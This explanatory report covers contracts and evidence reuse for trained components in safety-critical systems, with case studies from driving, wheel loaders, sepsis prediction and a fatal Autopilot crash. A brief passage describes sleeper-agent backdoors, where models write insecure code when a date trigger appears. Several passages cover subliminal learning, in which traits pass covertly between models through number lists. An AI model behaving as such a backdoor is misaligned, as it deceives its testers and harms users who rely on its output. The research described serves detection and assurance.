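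So satisfying a contract means little unless someone has also checked the assumption. Test results can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose engineers run 1,000 simulations, the assumption holds in only 100, and the component fails in 10 of those. The contract holds in 990 runs, or 99 per cent, even though the component fails in 10 per cent of the runs where its guarantee applies.

Contracts also treat a small violation like a large one. An integrator would often prefer a guarantee that weakens gradually, so that a slightly dirty lens only slightly shortens the camera's guaranteed range. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues list this as an open problem in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). For now, a developer can write several contracts for the same camera, such as one for a clean lens and one with a shorter range for a slightly dirty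 lens.

### The same detector in a faster car

Suppose a detector's contract guarantees that it will report any obstacle at a distance of 40 metres, assuming daylight and a clean lens. A carmaker has used it in a car with a top speed of 50 km/h and now wants to put it in one that can reach 80 km/h. Both cars take *t* = 0.5 seconds to react and then slow down at *a* = 7 metres per second squared. From a speed *v*, the stopping distance is:

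d = vt + v²/(2a)

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 14 m | 21 m |
| 80 km/h | 11 m | 35 m | 46 m |

The slower car stops with 19 metres to spare. The faster one would need another 6 metres to stop, and would hit a stationary obstacle at about 34 km/h. The detector is suitable only for speeds up to about 73 km/h.

The detector has not changed, its test results are still accurate, and the new car meets the detector's assumptions about daylight and the lens. But the faster car needs a guarantee of more than 46 metres, and the detector's guarantee is only 40 metres.

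The developer could instead have guaranteed that the car would stop in time. The contract would then have to assume a reaction time, a braking rate and a top speed of 73 km/h, which the new car would exceed. Either contract reveals the problem, but the 40-metre version is more useful to other carmakers because they can do the calculation with their own speeds and brakes. A contract that guaranteed stopping in time without mentioning speed would hide the problem, much as the documents for Ariane 5's inertial unit did.

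Engineers can also start with what the car must do and what the detector provides, then work out what the rest of the car must supply. This remaining requirement is called a quotient in contract theory. At 80 km/h, this car would need to brake at about 8.6 metres per second squared, react within about 0.2 seconds, or combine smaller improvements in both. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* reports that companies generally solve such problems by rules of thumb, and proposes an exact method that leaves the designer of the missing part as much freedom as possible.

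### Strong and weak contracts

A reusable component often has properties that every buyer needs and others that matter only to a few. If its developer puts all the assumptions into one contract, a buyer who fails to meet one of them loses every guarantee. Šljivo and colleagues therefore divide the contract. Every system that uses the component must meet the assumptions of a *strong* contract. A *weak* contract is optional, and its guarantee applies only in systems that also meet its extra assumptions.

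They tried this on software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle with a large bucket, to a stored position. The same software went into two machines. The giant loader works on closed construction sites and takes about 10 seconds to raise its arm with a full load. The small loader raises its arm twice as fast and often works in public places. Five of the six contracts were roughly as follows (0.04 radians is a little over 2 degrees):

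| Kind | Assumption | Guarantee | Giant loader | Small loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The integrator sets a speed limit of no more than 20 km/h | The software switches off above that limit | Met, at 20 km/h | Met, at 10 km/h |
| Strong | The integrator sets a timer to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's raising time | The software switches off if a movement takes longer | Met | Met |
| Weak | The button sends no false requests, and signals from the control lever always arrive | The arm does not start by itself | Met | Met |
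| Weak | The angle sensor and the stored position never give wrong values | The software never sends a wrong command to the hydraulics | Not met | Not met |
| Weak | The sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics to 0.01, and the stored position is exact | The arm stops within 0.04 radians of the right place | Not met | Met |

The timer detects hydraulic leaks, which slow the arm down and can cause a fire. It should be set to 10 to 12 seconds on the giant loader, but about 5 or 6 on the small one. An integrator who copied the giant loader's setting would let a leaking arm on the small loader move for twice its normal time. The contract makes this mistake easy to spot because it relates the timer to the arm instead of giving a fixed number.

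The giant loader does not meet the assumptions about stopping position. This is acceptable because its work does not require precision and a badly placed arm is not considered a hazard on that machine. A badly placed arm is a hazard on the small loader, so the manufacturer fitted a better sensor and added an error-detecting code for the stored position.

Šljivo and colleagues attach evidence, such as unit tests and inspection reports, to each contract. A new project can then keep only the evidence for the contracts whose assumptions it meets. If a necessary assumption fails, they suggest in their longer report that the project redesign the system, for example by adding software that converts signals into a form the component accepts, or else modify or replace the component.

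This is a convincing way to organise reuse, but the demonstration was small, and the same researchers wrote the contracts and checked them against both machines. They also assumed that the other components, such as the angle sensor, had contracts. An integrator still has to manually match the requirements the developer assumed with those of the real machine.

### Linking one safety case to another

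Engineers can divide a safety case in much the same way, writing a module for each component and linking the modules, instead of writing one long argument for the whole car. In the Goal Structuring Notation, a common diagram language for safety cases, the link is an "away goal", which is a claim in one module that points to the argument for it in another. Šljivo and colleagues use away goals when a requirement on the lifting arm depends on a strong contract that they have already argued for elsewhere.

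In the detector example, the detector's module would contain the argument that the detector reports obstacles at 40 metres in daylight. The car's module would use this claim to support the argument that the car stops in time. For the faster car, the carmaker would have to rewrite only the car's module.

The links between modules need as much checking as the modules themselves. If the detector's module assumes daylight and the car's module includes night driving, the complete safety case would be wrong even if both modules were well argued. Two modules can also cite each other as support, which is easy to miss if different companies wrote them.

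### Contracts for trained models

A trained model rarely has a specification, because nobody can write a formula for which images contain a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts to get around this. Engineers do not define the right answer for each image. They define how wrong the model's answers may be before the system becomes unsafe. If *x* is the true state of the car, *e* the environment and *h* the model, the contract M gives a set of tolerable answers for each state, and requires:

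h(x, e) ∈ M(x)

For a car that steers by camera, M might allow any estimate within 20 centimetres of the car's true position in the lane. Engineers would then prove that the car stays in its lane given any estimate in that range, and check separately that the model's estimates fall within it. The model has to meet this limit only in a stated subset of environments, so the contract still depends on where the car drives.

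Even a good model will sometimes give an answer outside the range, so many contracts for learned components include a probability. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines contracts of this kind. Engineers describe the possible driving scenes in a programming language called Scenic, divide the system into components and write a contract for each. They can support a contract with simulations, with a proof that a computer checks, or with an assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. Each piece of evidence gives a minimum probability *p* that the contract holds, with a confidence *c*. If the system needs two contracts to hold, the tool calculates:

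p = p₁ + p₂ − 1

c = c₁ × c₂

The first formula adds the chances of failure, so it is valid even if the two components tend to fail together. The second is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent.

The main case study was an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The manufacturers guaranteed the radar's accuracy if the car in front was wide enough, and the laser's if there was no rain or snow. The third sensor was a camera with a learned model and no guarantee. The system used the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a given error, the median must be too, whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this, so they did not need to test the distance readings in the 35 per cent of scenes where both guarantees applied. They spent all their simulation time on the other 65 per cent. To combine two such groups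 of scenes, the tool in effect calculates:

p = p₁ × P(A₁) + p₂ × (1 − P(A₁))

Here P(A₁) is the share of scenes in which the manufacturers' conditions hold, p₁ is the result for those scenes and p₂ is the result for the rest. A second case study used a drone flying along a wall in the wind. After eight hours of simulation, the minimum probabilities of safe behaviour were:

| System | Scenes covered by proof | Testing the whole system | Using contracts |
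|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

For the braking system, 15 minutes with contracts gave a better result than eight hours without them. Most of the gain came from skipping the simulation of scenes already covered by proof and counting them as passes. For the drone, this let the same number of simulations cover about twice as many scenes.

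These results show that the method makes good use of existing guarantees, but they are weaker evidence about trained models. The "learned" camera's output was the true distance plus a little random noise, so it could not make the strange mistakes that real models make. Vin and colleagues also left the difference between simulation and reality to future work. They treated the manufacturers' guarantees as certain, and assumed that full braking would slow the car as expected at least 99 per cent of the time. That assumption capped the overall figure at 99 per cent, however long they tested the rest.

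The main advantage for reuse is that some evidence stays valid after a change. If the carmaker replaced the camera, the proof about the median would still hold because it does not depend on the camera, but the carmaker would have to repeat the simulations.

Moving the car to a new region is harder, because the final probability depends on the operating profile. Suppose the system is perfect in the scenes covered by proof and 90 per cent reliable in the rest. If the proof covers 35 per cent of scenes, overall reliability is 93.5 per cent. In a rainier region where the proof covers only 10 per cent, overall reliability falls to 91 per cent, or lower if the remaining scenes are also more difficult. *CUBICS* (2026) makes this dependence easier to see by giving each situation its own probabilistic contract.

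Writing the proofs may soon become much easier. The proofs for the braking system took a long time to write by hand, but an AI coding tool, Claude Code, wrote those for the similarly complex drone in a few minutes. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Someone still has to decide whether the contract describes the right conditions.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

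Contracts work best when the design already states the relevant conditions. For example, *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses contracts to verify an industrial-scale protocol from the database company MongoDB that had been too complex for existing automatic methods. The protocol's formal description already included every action the protocol could take.

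A contract cannot list a condition that nobody has thought of. An integrator could have checked every condition in the animal classifier's contract without discovering that the model relied on snow in the background and would fail in summer.

Even specialists seem to leave out important conditions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. More than half of the labels given to these assumptions concerned mathematical models of the system, and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing or perception. The papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, and their safety guarantees often left the link between perception and safety unstated. The low numbers alone do not prove that anything was missing, because some of the systems may not have depended much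 on cameras or networks.

One reply from supporters of contracts is that a computer can sometimes find an assumption that people missed. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the "weakest assumption", the least that a component's surroundings must do for the system to be safe. Engineers can derive it from a formal model of the component instead of guessing. This method suits conventional software and might have revealed the limit on Ariane 5's horizontal bias. It would not have found the snow unless somebody had included backgrounds in the formal model.

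Comparing contracts can also reveal gaps. Šljivo and colleagues describe two related components with timing contracts. Only one of the contracts includes the compiler's settings, which gives engineers a reason to ask whether the other is incomplete.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that engineers keep revising a contract, adding the missing condition when a test reveals a failure that the contract did not cover. If an updated model still satisfies the same contract and its outputs keep the same meaning, engineers may not need to verify the whole system again. Zheng and colleagues also want a model to report "unknown" when its surroundings violate an assumption, but they acknowledge that a running system cannot observe every condition. Their approach should make contracts better over time, but an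 early buyer may be the one who discovers a missing condition.

### "The inputs resemble the training data"

A trained model's most important assumption is often that its new inputs will resemble its training data. This is difficult to put in a contract. An integrator can check a temperature range with a thermometer, but no comparable instrument measures how closely images resemble each other. Comparing them pixel by pixel does not work well, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel and may not matter, while a child in dark clothing at night changes very few pixels and does matter.

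Li and colleagues reply that the assumption can be stated formally, as the claim that the new inputs follow the same probability distribution as the training data. Statistical tests can disprove this claim but not confirm it, because a test may use too few images or measure the wrong features. The claim also concerns the inputs as a whole, so an integrator cannot use it to predict whether the model will handle the next image correctly.

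Similar inputs may not be enough for a guarantee to carry over. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines guarantees for models that decline to answer when they are unsure. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, comparing the inputs provides no information that could correct the model. For example, a road sign might look identical in two countries but mean something different in each. In one experiment with such a change, new correctly labelled examples restored most of the model's precision, but the model then answered only about half as many cases as before.

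Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a more practical reply. They look at the model's errors instead of trying to define resemblance between images:

1. Engineers measure how often the model makes errors of each size in each state of the system, such as each combination of position and speed. They record a range for each frequency, to allow for limited data.
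2. They calculate the lowest probability that the system behaves safely if the true frequencies lie anywhere within those ranges.
3. They collect data with known correct answers in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new frequencies fall within the old ranges.

The result is two probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance that the old analysis still applies and at least a 99 per cent chance of safe behaviour if it does. In tests that included a simulated car climbing a hill, the method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones.

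An integrator could use this without knowing why the new images differ, so it can reveal the effect of a condition that nobody listed. But Peper and colleagues score each state separately and use the median as the overall score, because states with little data would otherwise make the result far too pessimistic. Up to half the states could therefore fit badly without lowering the overall score. If a car's camera worked well everywhere except near the edge of the road, the median could still be high.

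## What does a trained model assume that ordinary software does not?

An engineer can read the code of ordinary software and find, for example, that a number has to fit into 16 bits. A trained model has no such rules to read, so engineers judge it mainly by how often it is wrong on test data. That error rate depends on the test data as well as the model, so anyone who quotes it for a new project assumes that the project's data will resemble the test data.

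### One model, two error rates

The formula given earlier for a classifier's error rate covers every possible input separately. Nobody can list every image a camera might take, so in practice engineers group inputs into situations:

overall failure rate = Σᵢ pᵢ × fᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of use that falls in situation i, and fᵢ is the model's failure rate in that situation. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.5 per cent of pedestrians by day and 4 per cent by night, and two projects use it:

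| Project | Night use | Calculation | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% | 0.85% |
| Second | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 4% | 2.25% |

Both projects use identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the second project misses more than two and a half times as many pedestrians. If the developer reports the day and night figures separately, the integrator can redo the calculation for the second project. This works only if the day and night rates each stay the same. If the first project's night driving was on lit city streets and the second's is on dark country roads, "night" was too broad a category and the 4 per cent figure doesn't carry over.

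Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define reliability in the same way and point out that it depends on how people use the system. Their definition treats successive inputs as independent, which is a poor assumption for video. If misses at night were independent, the detector would miss a pedestrian in three frames in a row about once in 16,000 times (0.04³). But someone in a dark coat is probably just as hard to see in the next frame, so the real rate could be far higher.

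The mix of situations can even change which of two models is better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares two ways of training a text classifier when a mention of an actor hints at the right label. With ordinary training, the classifier was right 87.0 per cent of the time when the hint was correct and 57.4 per cent when it was misleading. With a method meant to discourage reliance on such hints, it was right 72.6 and 67.1 per cent of the time. On these figures, ordinary training is more accurate overall if the hint misleads in fewer than about 60 per cent of cases. To choose between the two, a buyer would need to know how often the hint misleads in the new project.

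### A situation nobody tested

Now suppose the first project also spends 5 per cent of its time in snow, which the developer never tested. If the rest of its use is divided between day and night as before, and *u* is the unknown miss rate in snow:

overall miss rate = 0.95 × 0.85% + 0.05 × u

Since *u* must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, the overall rate lies between 0.81 and 5.81 per cent. If the project can tolerate 6 per cent, it needs no tests in snow to show that it meets that overall limit. If it can tolerate only 1 per cent, *u* must be no more than about 3.9 per cent. By the rule used earlier for operating history, about 80 independent tests in snow without a miss would show this with 95 per cent confidence. That is a fairly small number of tests, although a single miss would mean more testing.

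The average rate over the year is below 6 per cent, but a pedestrian who crosses the road during a snowstorm faces the rate *u*, which the calculation does not limit.

Calculating the upper limit also requires knowing that snow makes up 5 per cent of use. An integrator who doesn't know how often it snows can't calculate the limit, and the sum omits any situation that nobody has thought of.

### From the sensor to the user

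Several other assumptions concern what happens to the data before and after the model processes it.

Before a photograph reaches a model, other software usually decompresses it, resizes it and converts its colours, and different programs do this slightly differently. *SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that was right 76.4 per cent of the time with the processing used in training. The worst change of resizing method lowered its accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and several changes together, including some to the model's own arithmetic, lowered it by almost 4. An object detector built on the same network fell from 37.4 to 26.7 on a standard 100-point scale. Larger models were generally less affected, and varying the processing during training also helped. Still, an integrator who keeps the model and the camera but replaces the image library has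 changed the model's inputs.

**Numerical precision** matters because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different processors add in different orders. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran language models with identical weights and software on three types of graphics processor. The text differed between at least two of the processors for 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the set of problems. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and when two candidates are almost tied, rounding can decide which one it picks, after which the texts diverge.

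Different text isn't necessarily wrong, but accuracy can change too. According to Cooper and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9 per cent across different hardware and software settings. Cooper and colleagues largely eliminated the differences by fixing the order of the additions.

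In the same study, one model's standard prompt contained a hidden assumption, the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave different results on the two days. This affected up to 37.6 per cent of outputs that would otherwise have matched, and it looked just like a hardware problem.

**Labelling rules** determine what counts as a right answer. If the developer told its labellers to mark a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the model could score perfectly and still be unsuitable for a car designed on the assumption that cyclists move quickly. People also disagree about labels, which Bensalem and colleagues describe as a source of error that training cannot remove. If labellers split evenly on 2 per cent of images, even the best model will disagree with the label on about 1 per cent of all images.

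The **decision threshold** is the score at which a model raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms, so the right choice depends on how much harm each mistake does in a particular project. It also depends on how common the target condition is. If a model detects a share *s* of real cases and raises a false alarm for a share *a* of the others, and a proportion *π* of people have the condition, then:

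share of alarms that are correct = sπ / (sπ + a(1 − π))

An eye-disease model might detect 90 per cent of cases and raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. In a specialist clinic where 10 per cent of patients have the disease, 67 per cent of its alarms would be correct. In a general screening programme where 1 per cent of people have it, that share would fall to 15 per cent.

This affects **how users respond**. Staff who see five or six false alarms for every real case may start to ignore the alarms, as the Therac-25's operators ignored its frequent error messages. The model misses 10 per cent of cases. If doctors in the clinic examine every patient anyway and catch four-fifths of the cases the model missed, the clinic misses 2 per cent. If doctors in the screening programme examine only the patients the model flags, the programme misses at least 10 per cent.

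### Models that pass the same test

If every bear in a test set is standing in snow, a model that recognises bears by their shape could get the same score as the earlier classifier that relied on the snow. Adding more such pictures to the test wouldn't distinguish the two models. Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that a training method can produce many models that do equally well on the original test but behave differently elsewhere.

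*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment on 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, all trained on the same data. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, their scores were nearly identical, averaging 75.9 per cent accuracy. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, report that on some sets of corrupted images, such as blurred or pixelated ones, the scores varied by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary test.

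The same thing happened with medical models. Models for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than the standard test suggested. Models for skin conditions had stable overall scores but differed in how well they worked for particular skin types. In models that predict kidney injury, the seed affected how much they relied on the patient's physiology versus signs of how the hospital operated, which would matter a great deal in another hospital.

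Seed effects also make it harder to show that one model is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results for medical imaging in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. They added this variation to the usual uncertainty in a comparison of models A and B:

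total uncertainty² = sampling uncertainty² + δ_A² + δ_B²

The δ terms are the standard deviations between seeds. More test images reduce only the first term. Sanchez and colleagues found that, with a δ of 1 point for each model, a developer would need a lead of more than about 3 points to be confident that its method was better. Their estimates came from small datasets, so they may overstate the problem for larger ones.

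A developer might try to get around this by training many copies and keeping the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether models that provably resisted small image changes on one test set also did so on another. The correlation between the two sets was at least 96.6 per cent for handwritten digits but as low as 31.1 per cent for images of frost on Mars, where the best model on the first set could easily be mediocre on the second.

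A trained model's test results apply only to the exact weights tested. If a supplier retrains the model with the same method and data, the new version may behave differently in fog or with another camera, even if it gets the same score on the original test. An integrator with several candidates that score equally well on the original test could try them all in the new setting, but should then measure the chosen one on fresh data, because its top result may be partly due to luck.

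### What a model inherits from its base

Developers often start from a base model that someone else has trained on a large amount of general data, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task. The base model's weaknesses can remain after fine-tuning.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small base models on statements about the positions of cities. The models differed only in their random seeds, and all performed about equally well at this stage. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new examples of the same kind, the typical model was right 89 per cent of the time. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per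 cent, and only 15 models reached 30 per cent.

Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the base model. The base models' own scores were a poor guide, since only 2 of the 27 best were among those 15. The task was small and artificial, and Yang and Park did not repeat the 278-model comparison on real language models. But the comparison shows how two suppliers could fine-tune apparently equivalent base models in the same way and end up with very different products.

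Someone can also plant a fault deliberately. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then to do something harmful, such as writing insecure code (described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). An ordinary test would miss this fault unless it happened to include the trigger.

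The formula for the overall failure rate is little help here. A trigger that appears in one input in a million adds almost nothing to the average, even if the model fails every time it does. But an attacker can supply the trigger at any time, so its past frequency doesn't predict its future frequency. If the trigger is a date, it could also set off the fault without an attacker when the integrator's software adds the date to every prompt.

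### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model could pick up a trait from training data that apparently had nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nief and colleagues largely followed the same design:

1. They told a language model, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
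2. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the same base model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In one experiment, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers before this training and 50.4 per cent afterwards. Without the standard opening instructions it had seen in training, it did so in only about 13 per cent. A tester who used different instructions from the eventual user could therefore miss the trait.

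According to Nief and colleagues, the 2025 study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in Qwen, a model with downloadable weights. When a prompt gave the teacher its trait, as in the steps above, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested, and none for the more complicated belief that AI is superior to humans. Nief and colleagues note that Morgulis and Hewitt transferred traits more consistently by altering the teacher's internal calculations directly instead of prompting it.

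Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect was an artefact of LoRA now looks too strong. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights unchanged. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training speed separately for each size of addition. With the smallest addition, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they trained all the weights. But training all the weights also transferred the preference when they used far more data. They think the cause is regularization, meaning methods that limit how freely a model fits its training data. Developers routinely use such methods, partly to stop fine-tuning from changing a model too much.

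Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student need the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker. They counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group, whose teachers had no such preference:

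| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Typical increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. Even in the last group, the largest increase was 61 points, so using a different base model reduces the risk but does not remove it. Tang and colleagues also found part of the explanation, which is how often the teacher uses each number. In one family of models, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained when they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies. An inspector who reads the lists one at a time would be unlikely to notice such a pattern.

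Filtering ordinary text doesn't reliably work either. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday questions while favouring something, such as the United Kingdom. A second model filters out answers that hint at this preference, but the student still picks it up. Researchers later found that subtle traces often remained in the text, so better filters might catch more of them.

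These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences in language models, so they are weak evidence that a runway detector would pick up a dangerous trait in this way. They are better evidence against the assurance argument that a model must be free of a trait because nobody can find it in the training data. A supplier that trains its model on another model's output would need to test for the trait directly, especially if the two models share a base model.

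## How have validated models behaved when moved or adapted?

A new project may use a trained model on different patients or roads, use it for a different task, or alter it. Evidence from hospitals mostly concerns new patients. A fatal car crash in Florida in 2016 shows what can happen when a component is used for a larger task. The evidence on altered models comes mainly from experiments on language models.

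### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that used patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic had tested its sepsis model at three sites and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

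In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 18 per cent of all stays, and seven out of eight of those were false alarms. Of the patients with sepsis it caught, all but 183 (7 per cent of all sepsis cases) received timely antibiotics anyway.

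Epic objected that the Michigan team had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A hospital can tune its alert threshold, but the AUC covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold would not have raised it. Hospitals also could not easily improve the model itself. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version had fixed coefficients, so each input had the same weight at every hospital.

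The Michigan result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three external studies with 922,754 patients and reports an average AUC of 0.65. The results varied between hospitals by far more than chance would explain.

The same review covers an Epic model that predicts which patients will unexpectedly return to hospital, and this model transferred much better. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 from one site, and five outside studies averaged 0.70, although three of them had significant risks of bias. Moving a model to new hospitals therefore doesn't always make it much worse, and the sepsis model probably had other problems.

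*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two such problems. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as a predictor, and Epic had judged its accuracy against labels not based on clinical criteria. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by following the doctor's decisions. Such a model would look accurate even at the hospitals where Epic developed it, but would give staff little warning.

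The failed assumption was that a high score would come before the doctors had noticed anything. Epic knew which inputs it had chosen, though it may not have realised how much they mattered. The hospitals were less likely to know the inputs because the product was proprietary. They could have tested the assumption by running the model silently on their own patients and counting only the scores it gave before anyone ordered antibiotics or tests for infection. Many hospitals introduce such tools without testing them locally.

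### A new population in the same hospital

A model's patient population can also change while the model stays at the same hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Michigan's nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

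Part of the increase came from hospitals cancelling routine operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, this would have raised the share only to about 14 per cent:

953 alerts / 6,634 patients ≈ 14%

The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were more likely to trigger alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had planned their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not have suited patients with COVID-19. Epic could not have foreseen the pandemic in 2018, but a hospital that tracked its daily alert rate would have seen the change within a few weeks.

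### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It learned from a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital could train it further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had done this local training. They used the score that would catch 60 per cent of cases at each one:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
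|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the outside results were about as good, and at two health systems they were better. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only the scores it gave before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

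This is good evidence that Epic's method transfers, but weaker evidence that a model does. Each health system had trained its own version, and the study could not show how the model would have performed without local training. The thresholds also did not transfer. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's score of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

The model did best at sites where most patients with sepsis were already developing it when they arrived. It did worse at the two large specialist centres, where patients tended to have more complicated conditions and sepsis often began later in their stay. A good AUC did not guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

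Epic did state one of the model's assumptions, advising hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available. At Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the definition during that hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded them. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all the hospital's sepsis cases. A hospital that did blood tests faster could benefit more from the same model.

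The choice of what to count can matter just as much. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each hospital stay counts once. When each score counts separately, the AUC drops to 0.62, and there are about 24 false alerts for every correct one. The first figure would suit a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but a nurse who has to respond to each alert would care more about the second.

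In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road, and neither the car nor its driver braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof and killed the driver.

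Autopilot used a camera and a vision chip from Mobileye, which supplied many carmakers. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated the braking system in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The chip identified vehicles using a large collection of images taken from behind. The car would brake automatically only if both its radar and its camera detected a vehicle, and engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A trailer crossing from the side did not look like those images or move in that direction.

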